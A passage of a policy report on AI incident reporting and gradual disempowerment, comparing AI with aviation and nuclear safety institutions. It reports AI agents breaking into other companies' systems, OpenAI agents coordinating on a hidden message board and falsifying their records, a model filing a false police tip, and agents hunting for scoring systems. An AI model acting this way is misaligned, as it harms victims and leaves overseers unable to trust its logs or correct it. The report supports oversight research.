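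Both depend heavily on what journalists or other outsiders can find out. OpenAI's agents were using their message board in May 2026, but a database built from public reports could not have recorded it until August. The count also rises when the press pays more attention, even if the danger hasn't increased. NASA's aviation reports have a similar weakness, but they come from people who were in the cockpit.

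The OECD's definitions are broader than its sources. It distinguishes an *AI incident*, which has caused harm, from an *AI hazard*, which could plausibly lead to an incident and can include near misses. In 2025 it published a common framework for describing incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. These include what happened, how severe the harm was and what the AI system was supposed to do. If regulators in different countries adopted the framework, researchers could compare their reports. For now, nobody is required to use it, and press coverage rarely includes the technical details. A journalist could report that a model had filed visa applications, but would need Anthropic's logs to explain why.

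### What listed companies tell investors

In the United States, publicly traded companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They may have to mention other serious AI failures when they disclose their risks.

AI failures rarely seem to come to light through the 8-K, the form on which companies announce important events to investors. Between November 2022 and September 2025, 1,741 companies filed 7,856 of these forms that concerned AI, and nearly all were about commercial matters such as licensing deals and financial results. Safety rarely came up, although a full analysis of the wording might find more. The companies may still have complied with the law, because a chatbot's dangerous medical advice may seriously affect the person who follows it but hardly change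 the profits of a trillion-dollar company. Filings to investors are therefore a poor place to look for near misses, which by definition have cost the company little.

Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026. Once it is listed, it will have to tell investors about incidents large enough to affect its value, but probably not about smaller ones such as twenty incomplete visa forms.

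## Proposed learning institutions for AI and whether the models transfer

Researchers, technology companies and the state of California have proposed ways to close these gaps, most of which borrow from aviation or nuclear power. Whether they would work depends partly on whether AI shares the conditions that helped those industries learn.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, dams and pesticides. It describes any reporting system by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for NASA's aviation reporting system.

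| Choice | Options | NASA's system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
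| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database |

The fourth choice is how early to collect reports. An agent that can delete any file is a hazard. Connecting it to a hospital's records creates a situation. If it deletes the records and the hospital restores them from a backup before any patient suffers, that is a near miss.

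The policy goal of an incident reporting system limits the other choices in its design. Wei and Heim found that these systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because people won't volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. They suggest AI may need a separate system for each goal.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. Pilots have little reason to hide such collisions, so that figure is probably near the upper limit for voluntary reporting. With AI, the developer has the model's records, the customer knows what the agent was asked to do, and the victim sees the damage.

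### What an investigator would need to see

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of an incident into three kinds:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions.
- **Contextual factors** come from the task and its surroundings, such as a vague request or a web page with hidden commands.
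- **Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

For the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the contextual factors included a live police form and instructions that did not rule out submitting it. The cognitive error may have been treating a real appeal for witnesses as practice material. A system factor would be anything in training that led the model to invent a sighting.

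To find out which of these mattered, investigators need logs of what the agent read, reasoned and did; documentation of the system and access to it; and information about the agent's tools. With access to the model, they could repeat the task with clearer instructions. If the model then stopped inventing witnesses, the original instructions were probably a large part of the cause.

Even complete access may not reveal why a model failed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the cause was a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

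### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation, made seven recommendations in September 2026 for improving the American state laws and the EU's rules:

1. Mandatory reporting should include near misses.
2. It should also include incidents during training, testing and internal use, where developers found most of the 2026 cases.
3. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI had chosen the period that METR could study.
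4. It should be easier to identify whose agent did something. The public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face five days after the victim announced the break-in.
5. Rules should specify which data developers must keep.
6. Governments should try out safe harbours for early and candid reports.
7. Developers should have to plan repairs, someone should check that they carry them out, and the lessons should reach the whole industry.

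The first recommendation departs from NASA's voluntary model but has some support from aviation. Controllers near Reagan National filed more than three times as many mandatory as voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters.

These recommendations are strongest on what happens after somebody finds an incident. A duty to report near misses would not have made Anthropic search its old test records, and it could discourage a company from searching if it fears what it would have to report.

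### The industry's draft exchange

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. On August 4 the alliance published draft guidelines for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the alliance had more than 120 member organisations by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

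Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of incident that members would have to report, in addition to certain near misses:

- An AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would have to report such an event even if the agent believed its surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic's three break-ins would count. The false police tip might not, because the model used a form open to anyone.

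The deadlines combine what Axios reports with a rule on customers described by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive:

| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, where appropriate |
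| 90 days | Report progress on repairs |

Members of SAFE would preserve the agent's prompts, its actions, and the permissions and credentials it used. The group would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), it might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies could run directly. Companies could then learn from each other's failures much faster than airlines do, since an airline has to read a warning and work out what to check.

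SAFE is still a proposal, which the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presented as a request for comments in early September. In October, the alliance's members did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Without OpenAI and Anthropic as members, the exchange would have no right to reports from the two companies whose agents caused the summer's main incidents.

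### California's recommendations

California published a more demanding plan on November 18, 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state, rather than the companies, should set basic safety standards. Independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment.

The state would license these auditors. They would have to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state might assign auditors to companies, so that a company could not choose a lenient one. METR employee Rif Saurous had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep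 AI companies willing to work with them.

Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. State officials could order them to shut down a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. After each shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

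The permanent auditors might find incidents that a developer had missed, because they would examine its systems before anything went wrong. In May 2026, for example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's network records could have asked why supposedly separate agents were leaving notes for one another.

The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

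### How AI compares with aviation and nuclear power

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters are personally at risk | Yes, crews are on the plane | Yes, staff work at the plant | Rarely |
| The receiver cannot punish or profit | Yes, NASA | Partly: the operators' institute cannot close a plant, but its grades affect insurance | Not yet |
| Safe harbour | Yes, for individuals, within limits | Reviews are confidential, but the regulator can still punish | No general one |
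| Outsiders can detect unreported events | Often, with radar | Often, through inspections | Sometimes |
| Few operators share liability | No | Yes | Few leading developers, but no shared liability |
| Lessons stay relevant for years | Usually | Usually | Uncertain |

Pilots have a personal safety reason to report hazards, since a pilot who reports a confusing chart may have to use it again next week. An engineer whose AI agent breaks into another company is in no physical danger. But personal risk does not guarantee reports. The Army brigade whose helicopter crashed near Reagan National had filed no hazard reports in the previous year.

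SAFE is meant to be a neutral receiver of reports, but some of the companies drafting it sell security products and might gain from recommending particular controls. The federal centre at NIST does not enforce the law or sell anything, but the reports it receives might still reach the FTC.

Pilots have a strong reason to report a mistake when a controller may have seen it. AI developers, however, usually hold the only complete record of what their agents did. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed theirs.

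**Shared liability.** None of GovAI's seven recommendations would make developers pay for one another's accidents. Such liability would give each developer a financial reason to inspect its competitors. But nuclear operators founded their institute when their shared liability was small and they mainly feared the public and the regulator. AI developers now face similar pressure, because California's rules would apply to companies that had no part in the Hugging Face attack. They have been slower to organise, perhaps because they compete for the same customers, while electric utilities in 1979 mostly served separate regions.

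Liability also works only if courts and insurers still function after the accident. It could encourage precautions against an irreversible catastrophe only indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller accidents with the same causes.

The warning from Davis-Besse was still accurate when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island 18 months later, because the reactors had not changed. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period, so a lesson from one model may go out of date sooner. But some lessons can still apply to a model's successors. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in January 2026, and Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 later did the same.

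Lessons about contextual factors should last longest, because any future agent may look for a way around an impossible task or use a network connection that its operators thought they had closed. Lessons about a particular model's training are more likely to become outdated. California's plan would also let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors, which could give people more time to learn from each model.

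### Better records, but identical mistakes

One advantage AI has over the older industries is that developers can record nearly everything an agent does. According to SiliconANGLE, Uber uses a system to reconstruct the causes of agents' actions in more than 200,000 sessions a day. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an agent monitors everything it does, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

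Investigators can also replay an AI incident many times, which they cannot do with a plane crash. If an agent escaped in 40 of 1,000 replays, the developer would know that the escape was not a freak event. The developer could run the replays again to check a repair, although the model might recognise them as tests and the outside websites it used may have changed.

The records are not always trustworthy, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs. Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that a model may learn to hide bad intentions if developers penalise it for writing them down. A company that trained its model this way could damage the evidence it would need after an accident.

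The second advantage is that a developer can correct every copy of a model that runs on its own servers within hours, whereas an airline has to repair its planes one at a time. Developers lack this advantage with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they cannot force users to install the correction. An update can also spread a new fault just as quickly, as happened when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

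Using identical copies also makes it harder to learn from other people's failures. Suppose 100 power companies each have a 1% chance a year of a serious failure by their AI agent. If they use different models that fail independently, they should expect about ten failures in ten years, and the chance of none is about 1 in 23,000. If they all use one model that fails everywhere at once, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures in ten years. When the failure comes, it hits all 100 companies at once, so none of them can learn from another's accident first.

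### Whom a safe harbour should protect

Aviation's safe harbour protects individuals, but most proposals for AI would protect companies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests shielding companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. Companies control the logs and usually decide what to disclose, so a scheme that protected only their employees would miss much of the evidence.

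There is still a good case for protecting individuals who report problems. Staff at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board well before the attack, but the warning may never have reached the right leaders. An engineer who could report confidentially to an outside body could have raised the problem without relying on that internal route. California's plan would help by extending existing whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. It would do less for problems that staff don't recognise, and the people on call in June had advised that the test need not stop.

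A third group is outside researchers, who may break a company's terms of use just by studying its model. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that developers offer a safe harbour to good-faith researchers. This protection seems the easiest of the three to defend, since these researchers are usually looking for someone else's mistakes.

Aviation's terms would need changes to apply to a company. A pilot loses the protection if they committed another violation in the previous five years, but a company running hundreds of thousands of tests could have several violations in a month. The protection also covers only inadvertent violations, which are harder to identify in a company where one team has seen a warning and another has not.

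A safe harbour also works best when silence is risky. Let $D$ be what it costs a company to disclose a near miss, $F$ what it costs if outsiders discover one the company has concealed, and $q$ the chance that they do. A company that cares only about money will report if

$$D < qF, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{D}{F}.$$

If disclosure costs a company \$2 million and discovery costs it \$20 million, it will report only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. A safe harbour that reduces the cost of disclosure to \$500,000 lowers that threshold to 2.5%, but the company still stays silent if the chance of discovery is 1%. If auditors raise the chance to 5%, the company reports with the safe harbour but not without it. Penalties for concealment would also help by raising the cost of discovery, and IAPS recommends them for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

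### Candid reports and lawsuits

SAFE offers companies no formal legal protection. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a software vendor's blog post, quotes the draft, under which regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights". The post warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member had preserved for SAFE. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the proposal had met very little resistance, but the companies with the most to disclose had not joined.

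The danger of lawsuits is real. In the same week as Newsom's recommendations, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

However, broad immunity would be unfair to victims. Hugging Face should not lose its right to compensation just because OpenAI later wrote an honest report. Lawsuits can also reveal facts that a company would rather keep private, and they give developers a reason to prevent accidents.

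One compromise would keep the report out of court but allow the original logs as evidence. Similarly, in aviation, the FAA cannot use a pilot's report to NASA to punish the pilot but can use its own radar records. Companies might respond by keeping fewer logs, so the compromise would also need GovAI's rule on what data they must preserve.

Near misses are a sensible place to start offering legal protection for AI incident reports. The FAA promises pilots who file reports protection from its own penalties but not from passengers' lawsuits, yet pilots send thousands of reports a month. One reason may be that most near misses leave nobody with an injury to sue over. Governments could therefore offer generous protection to those who report AI near misses without taking much away from victims.

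### Confidential reports and public lessons

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among the thousands who report each month. It is much harder to keep an AI developer anonymous, because only a few companies train the most advanced models. Readers would probably recognise a report about hundreds of agents attacking a website that hosts AI models, even with the names removed.

Developers therefore have to trust the body that receives their reports to limit what it publishes. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to a summary by the California Legislature, and the state will publish only an anonymised summary once a year. This protects developers, but a lesson published a year later may come after the model it concerns has been replaced.

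Too much secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether the system works, as with the nuclear institute's unpublished grades. A business deciding whether to let an AI agent make payments would want to know how often such agents have exceeded their limits.

Publishing everything at once would also be risky, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a system could help criminals repeat the attack. Software companies often withhold the details of a flaw until they have fixed it. An AI exchange could do the same while promptly telling everyone, for example, that agents given impossible tasks had started looking for the scoring system.

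### Industry or public control

SAFE would let government agencies take part only as "non-controlling observers". Its members would contribute technical knowledge that few governments have, and they might speak more freely without a regulator in charge. But they also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, acknowledged to Tech.eu that some members will always ask whether sharing is best for their own company.

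The nuclear industry also struggled with reluctant members. At Peach Bottom, peer pressure achieved little until the NRC shut the plant down. If a SAFE member ignored a recommendation, the exchange would need a regulator with similar powers or a sanction of its own, such as higher insurance costs.

California would have those powers, but using them could discourage developers from voluntarily reporting near misses, because the office that received a report could use it to help shut down the developer's model. The state already partly separates reporting from enforcement. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law. California could go further by sending near-miss reports to a body with no part in shutdown decisions, except when a report revealed an imminent danger.

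The most serious cases need an investigator independent of both the company and its regulator. After the collision near Reagan National, the NTSB could criticise the FAA for ignoring years of warnings. California's emergency office would have to judge its own work if it investigated an AI accident it had failed to prevent.

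## Slow delegation that produces no incident

An independent investigator needs an incident to investigate, but an organization can gradually hand decisions to AI without causing one. Suppose a bank lets an AI system screen loan applications, and a loan officer approves each decision. The system does well, so after two years the officers check only the refusals. After four years they check one case in fifty, and the bank stops replacing officers who retire. After ten years, fewer borrowers default than ever before, but nobody at the bank can judge a loan without the system.

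The bank never had an incident to report. Each step succeeded by the managers' own standard, and each success gave them a reason to take the next step. If most firms and government offices did the same, a society could lose the ability to change course even though it never had a failure to learn from.

### How control could pass without a failure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could end in an irreversible catastrophe. Their argument has six steps:

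1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, though not always and not automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police.
3. If AI systems do the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and so have less reason to listen to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.
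4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble spreads from one institution to another. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying. If the state taxes those profits to support people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on the state just when it has stopped depending on them.
6. If all these institutions drift in the same direction, people could lose the power to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually even the means to survive.

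The drift can continue while every AI system does exactly what its operator asked. The federal guidance of October 2026 defines a control incident as an *uninstructed* action, so a company could follow the guidance perfectly and have nothing to report.

Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme outcome in which people can't afford land, energy or food. That would be hard to miss, and people would presumably protest while they still could. The paper also describes a milder outcome, in which people grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. This outcome fits the objection better, because growth and good public services would look like proof that delegation was working.

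The argument relies on a series of plausible incentives, most of which nobody has measured. It also depends on AI becoming a cheaper substitute for people in nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century despite many waves of automation, but argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies and states still needed people for important work, people would keep some of their influence.

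### Small disruptions and a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

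Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with an imaginary 2040 in which fake videos have ruined public debate, criminals have hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these, but together they leave it too fragile to withstand a shock it could once have absorbed. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission looks minor.

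Her accumulative path is gradual but full of events. An incident database could record the fake videos and the attacks, but it would be hard to see that they add up. The FAA failed in a similar way near Reagan National Airport, where nobody routinely added up the close passes. Better analysis of incidents might therefore give warning of accumulative risk, but it could not detect a bank that delegates successfully for ten years without producing an incident.

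*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups the two scenarios as gradual loss of control, which no single AI system causes. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen after AI is developed, in how society uses AI and whether people's needs are met. Most AI incident rules apply to developers, who don't control decisions such as how many loan officers a bank employs.

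### Why seeing the danger may not be enough

Even if the bank's managers agree with all this, they may keep delegating to AI for fear of losing business. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete.

Let $c$ be what the bank saves each year by dropping human approval, and $H$ the expected yearly harm to society as a whole from doing so. The bank bears only a share $s$ of that harm. If it cares only about money, it will drop approval whenever

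$$c > sH.$$

If the bank saves \$5 million by delegating and bears 2% of an expected harm of \$50 million, its own share is \$1 million, so it delegates. If a careful study then shows that the expected harm is \$200 million, the bank's share rises to \$4 million, and it still delegates, even though it has learned that the danger is four times as great as it thought. The expected harm would have to exceed \$250 million to change its decision.

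Restraint may also become more expensive over time. As rivals delegate and cut their prices, a bank that keeps its loan officers loses customers as well as the savings from delegating.

Companies sometimes pause valuable work. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in the summer of 2026, but only after their agents had broken into other organisations. Slow delegation produces no such incident to make stopping seem obviously right.

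One remedy is to make each company bear a larger share of the harm, as nuclear operators do through shared liability and insurance. Another is to require every bank to keep a minimum number of people who can judge loans, so that no bank loses business by keeping them. Kulveit and colleagues consider limits like these useful mainly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more companies will try to get round it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't.

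### How aviation noticed a fading skill

Aviation is the best counter-example because it detected a slow loss of skill caused by delegating to machines. Airline pilots had gradually handed most of their flying to autopilots and computers, and some were getting worse at flying by hand.

The inquiry that found this began after a crash on April 26, 1994, when the crew of a China Airlines Airbus and its autopilot made opposing control inputs during an approach to Nagoya, Japan, and 264 people died. The FAA formed a team with NASA, European regulators and university researchers to study how crews and automation interact. The team published its findings in 1996 as *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*.

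The team studied pilots' confidential reports, research papers and problems in training as well as accidents, and it interviewed airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations. It looked beyond accidents because people in the industry had often told it that a design must be safe if it had not yet caused one. It concluded that manual skills were deteriorating among pilots who used automation frequently or flew long routes. Some long-haul pilots made only two or three landings a month.

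Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported that government and industry had begun a study to update these findings. The result, by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), drew on a wider range of evidence:

| Source | Amount | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports | 26 | What investigators could reconstruct afterwards |
| Reports on major incidents | 20 | Among other things, how crews prevented an accident |
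| Confidential reports to NASA | 734 | What people on the spot noticed and intended |
| Flights watched by trained observers | 9,155 | How crews fly when nothing goes wrong |
| Interviews | 18 organisations | What airlines, trainers and manufacturers suspected |

The observed flights matter most for slow delegation, because nobody has to wait for an incident or decide to report one. For example, observers recorded what happened when planes came in to land without being properly stabilised. In 87% of cases the plane landed safely within all its limits, and in another 10% it landed safely but exceeded one, for instance by touching down slightly long. In the remaining 3% the crew broke off the landing and climbed away to try again (a go-around). The plane exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for its flaps, during 98% of these go-arounds. The passengers were unharmed, but the airlines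 learned that crews had trouble with a manoeuvre they rarely performed.

The group found that mistakes in manual handling had contributed to more than 60% of the accidents it reviewed. This is limited evidence of a decline in manual skill, because the group had chosen accidents that involved control of the flight path and had no matching figure from an earlier period. Almost everyone it interviewed mentioned a possible loss of manual skill, but few could prove it, because airlines did not usually collect data on how well their pilots flew by hand. A 1995 study by Veillette provided better evidence. It found significant differences in manual control between pilots of more and less automated aircraft, particularly when something had gone wrong.

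The accident rate was also the lowest it had ever been, partly because of automation. Delegation can make an activity safer overall while leaving people less able to cope on the rare occasions when they have to take over from the machine.

### What the airlines and regulators changed

A minister told the British Parliament that the 1996 report made 51 recommendations (Hansard, 1997). By 2013 regulators had updated their rules for autopilots and added a rule on designs that lead crews into error. Many airlines had also begun teaching pilots to keep track of what the autopilot was doing.

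Manual flying had received less attention. Seventeen years after the first report, the Flight Deck Automation Working Group warned that the problem might be getting worse. Some airlines preferred their pilots to use the automation because it flew more precisely. At least one had changed its policy, paying for an extra simulator session for every pilot and encouraging them to fly by hand more often. The group recommended that all pilots get opportunities to practise manual flying.

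In November 2013 the FAA required airlines to train pilots in recovering from stalls and in flying some departures and arrivals by hand, and gave them until 2019 to comply. Congress had ordered part of this training after a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, killed 50 people. ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training, also took up the group's findings in its *Recommendation 16-10*, on airlines' policies for managing the flight path. It later warned that a newer kind of automation, which handles information for pilots, might also erode their skills.

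Aviation found a loss that had gone largely unmeasured, but it took one crash to start the search and another to bring in some of the new training. The 1996 team had foreseen the difficulty in getting training adopted when it wrote that economic pressure discourages safety improvements that have no strong link to an accident.

Aviation also has advantages that many users of AI lack. Everyone agrees on what a good landing looks like, pilots still make some by hand, and the FAA can impose the same training on every American airline. A government department that has delegated its policy analysis to AI may have no agreed standard for judging whether its staff are getting worse at analysis.

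### Doctors working without their AI

A similar loss may be possible within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, that doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to highlight suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

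If the rate had stayed the same, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Probably none of these cases would have produced an incident report, because a doctor who misses a growth doesn't know it was there.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so it cannot establish that the AI caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Even if the AI was responsible, the effect could be much smaller than the reported estimate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

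The researchers could make the comparison only because the centres were in a trial that still assigned some examinations to doctors working without AI. If doctors had used AI to examine every patient, nobody would have known whether their own skills had changed.

### Measuring how much people have delegated

If slow delegation produces no incidents, people could track the delegation itself. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

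Counts of human approvals and overrides can mislead. If a loan officer approves 400 of the system's decisions in an eight-hour day, the bank can say that a person approves every loan, but the officer has only 72 seconds for each. If the officer rarely overrules the system, the system may be excellent, or the officer may not really be checking. To find out which, the bank could secretly add 50 applications that it knows are bad and have the system recommend them. If the officer catches only five, the bank has already delegated the decision to the system, even if its procedures require a person to approve every loan.

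*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) applies similar thinking to AI companies that use AI to do their own research. It proposes separate measures of how much work AI does, how much oversight that work needs and how much it gets. One measure is the share of AI-written code and analyses that have defects, grouped by how closely people checked them. If lightly checked work has far more defects than closely checked work, the company has probably reduced its oversight too soon.

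Some companies have begun to publish figures on how much work they delegate to AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising. OpenAI reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. These figures are valuable because they cover delegation that works, which no incident report would include.

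The companies control these measures. Anthropic decided what counts as leading, used its own models to make the ratings, and can stop publishing the figure at any time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of the published measures covers how well staff understand the work, and that neither company has set a level at which it would limit automation. Anthropic has therefore not committed to any action if its figure rises from 26% to 60%.

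Governments can collect some data themselves. The UK AI Security Institute studied 177,000 tools made for AI agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and that most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many were meant for finance and business operations.

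Because a government body did the counting, AI developers could not choose what to leave out. But a download is only weak evidence of delegation. The person who downloaded a payment tool might never use it, might approve every payment, or might let an agent use it to run a whole accounts department. Someone would have to ask the businesses how they use the tools. Similarly, Matias and Zhang think incident reports should come from the whole chain of companies that supply and use AI, since developers often can't see what people do with models they have released for download.

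### Practising without the AI

Regular drills would show whether people can still do the work themselves. A hospital could have its doctors examine some patients without AI, and a bank could have its loan officers assess old applications whose outcomes it knows.

The drills would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in the Polish study, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and another 820 after it. One doctor doing 20 a month would take almost three and a half years to complete the second 820. Hospitals could pool their results, but a manager would learn very little from testing each doctor one afternoon a year.

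Drills can also harm patients, because if AI helps doctors find cancers, some patients examined without it will be worse off. Pilots avoid this problem by practising in simulators. Doctors could similarly practise on recorded videos, although spotting a growth on a recording is easier than steering a camera to find it.

### Testing whether a delegation can be reversed

People may keep their skills and still be unable to take the work back. Let $W$ be how long an organisation can manage without its AI system, and $R$ how long it needs to put people back in charge. It can reverse the delegation only if

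$$R < W.$$

Suppose the bank could stop lending for ten days before its customers suffered serious harm. In the first year, its loan officers could take over from the system the next morning. By the tenth year, hiring and training new ones might take nine months, so $R$ would have risen from one day to about 270. The bank passed the point of no return when $R$ exceeded ten days, but it didn't notice because it never tried to switch the system off.

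$R$ can rise before the bank delegates anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills they think AI will soon take over, which would leave the bank with fewer people to hire.

The bank could test this by running one branch without the system for a week each year, and recording how long the change took and which decisions staff could not make. A test at one branch would miss some dependencies, such as a supplier whose AI accepts orders only from other AI systems. It would also not show whether the bank could stay competitive if it kept the system off while its competitors kept using theirs.

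Such tests can be misleading when everyone delegates at once. Suppose ten banks each pass by bringing in the same firm of 50 retired loan officers. Any one bank could switch off its system safely, but if all ten use the same AI model and it fails, they will all need those 50 people on the same day. This is another common-cause failure. A bank testing by itself would not discover it, but a regulator could by making all ten run the test in the same week.
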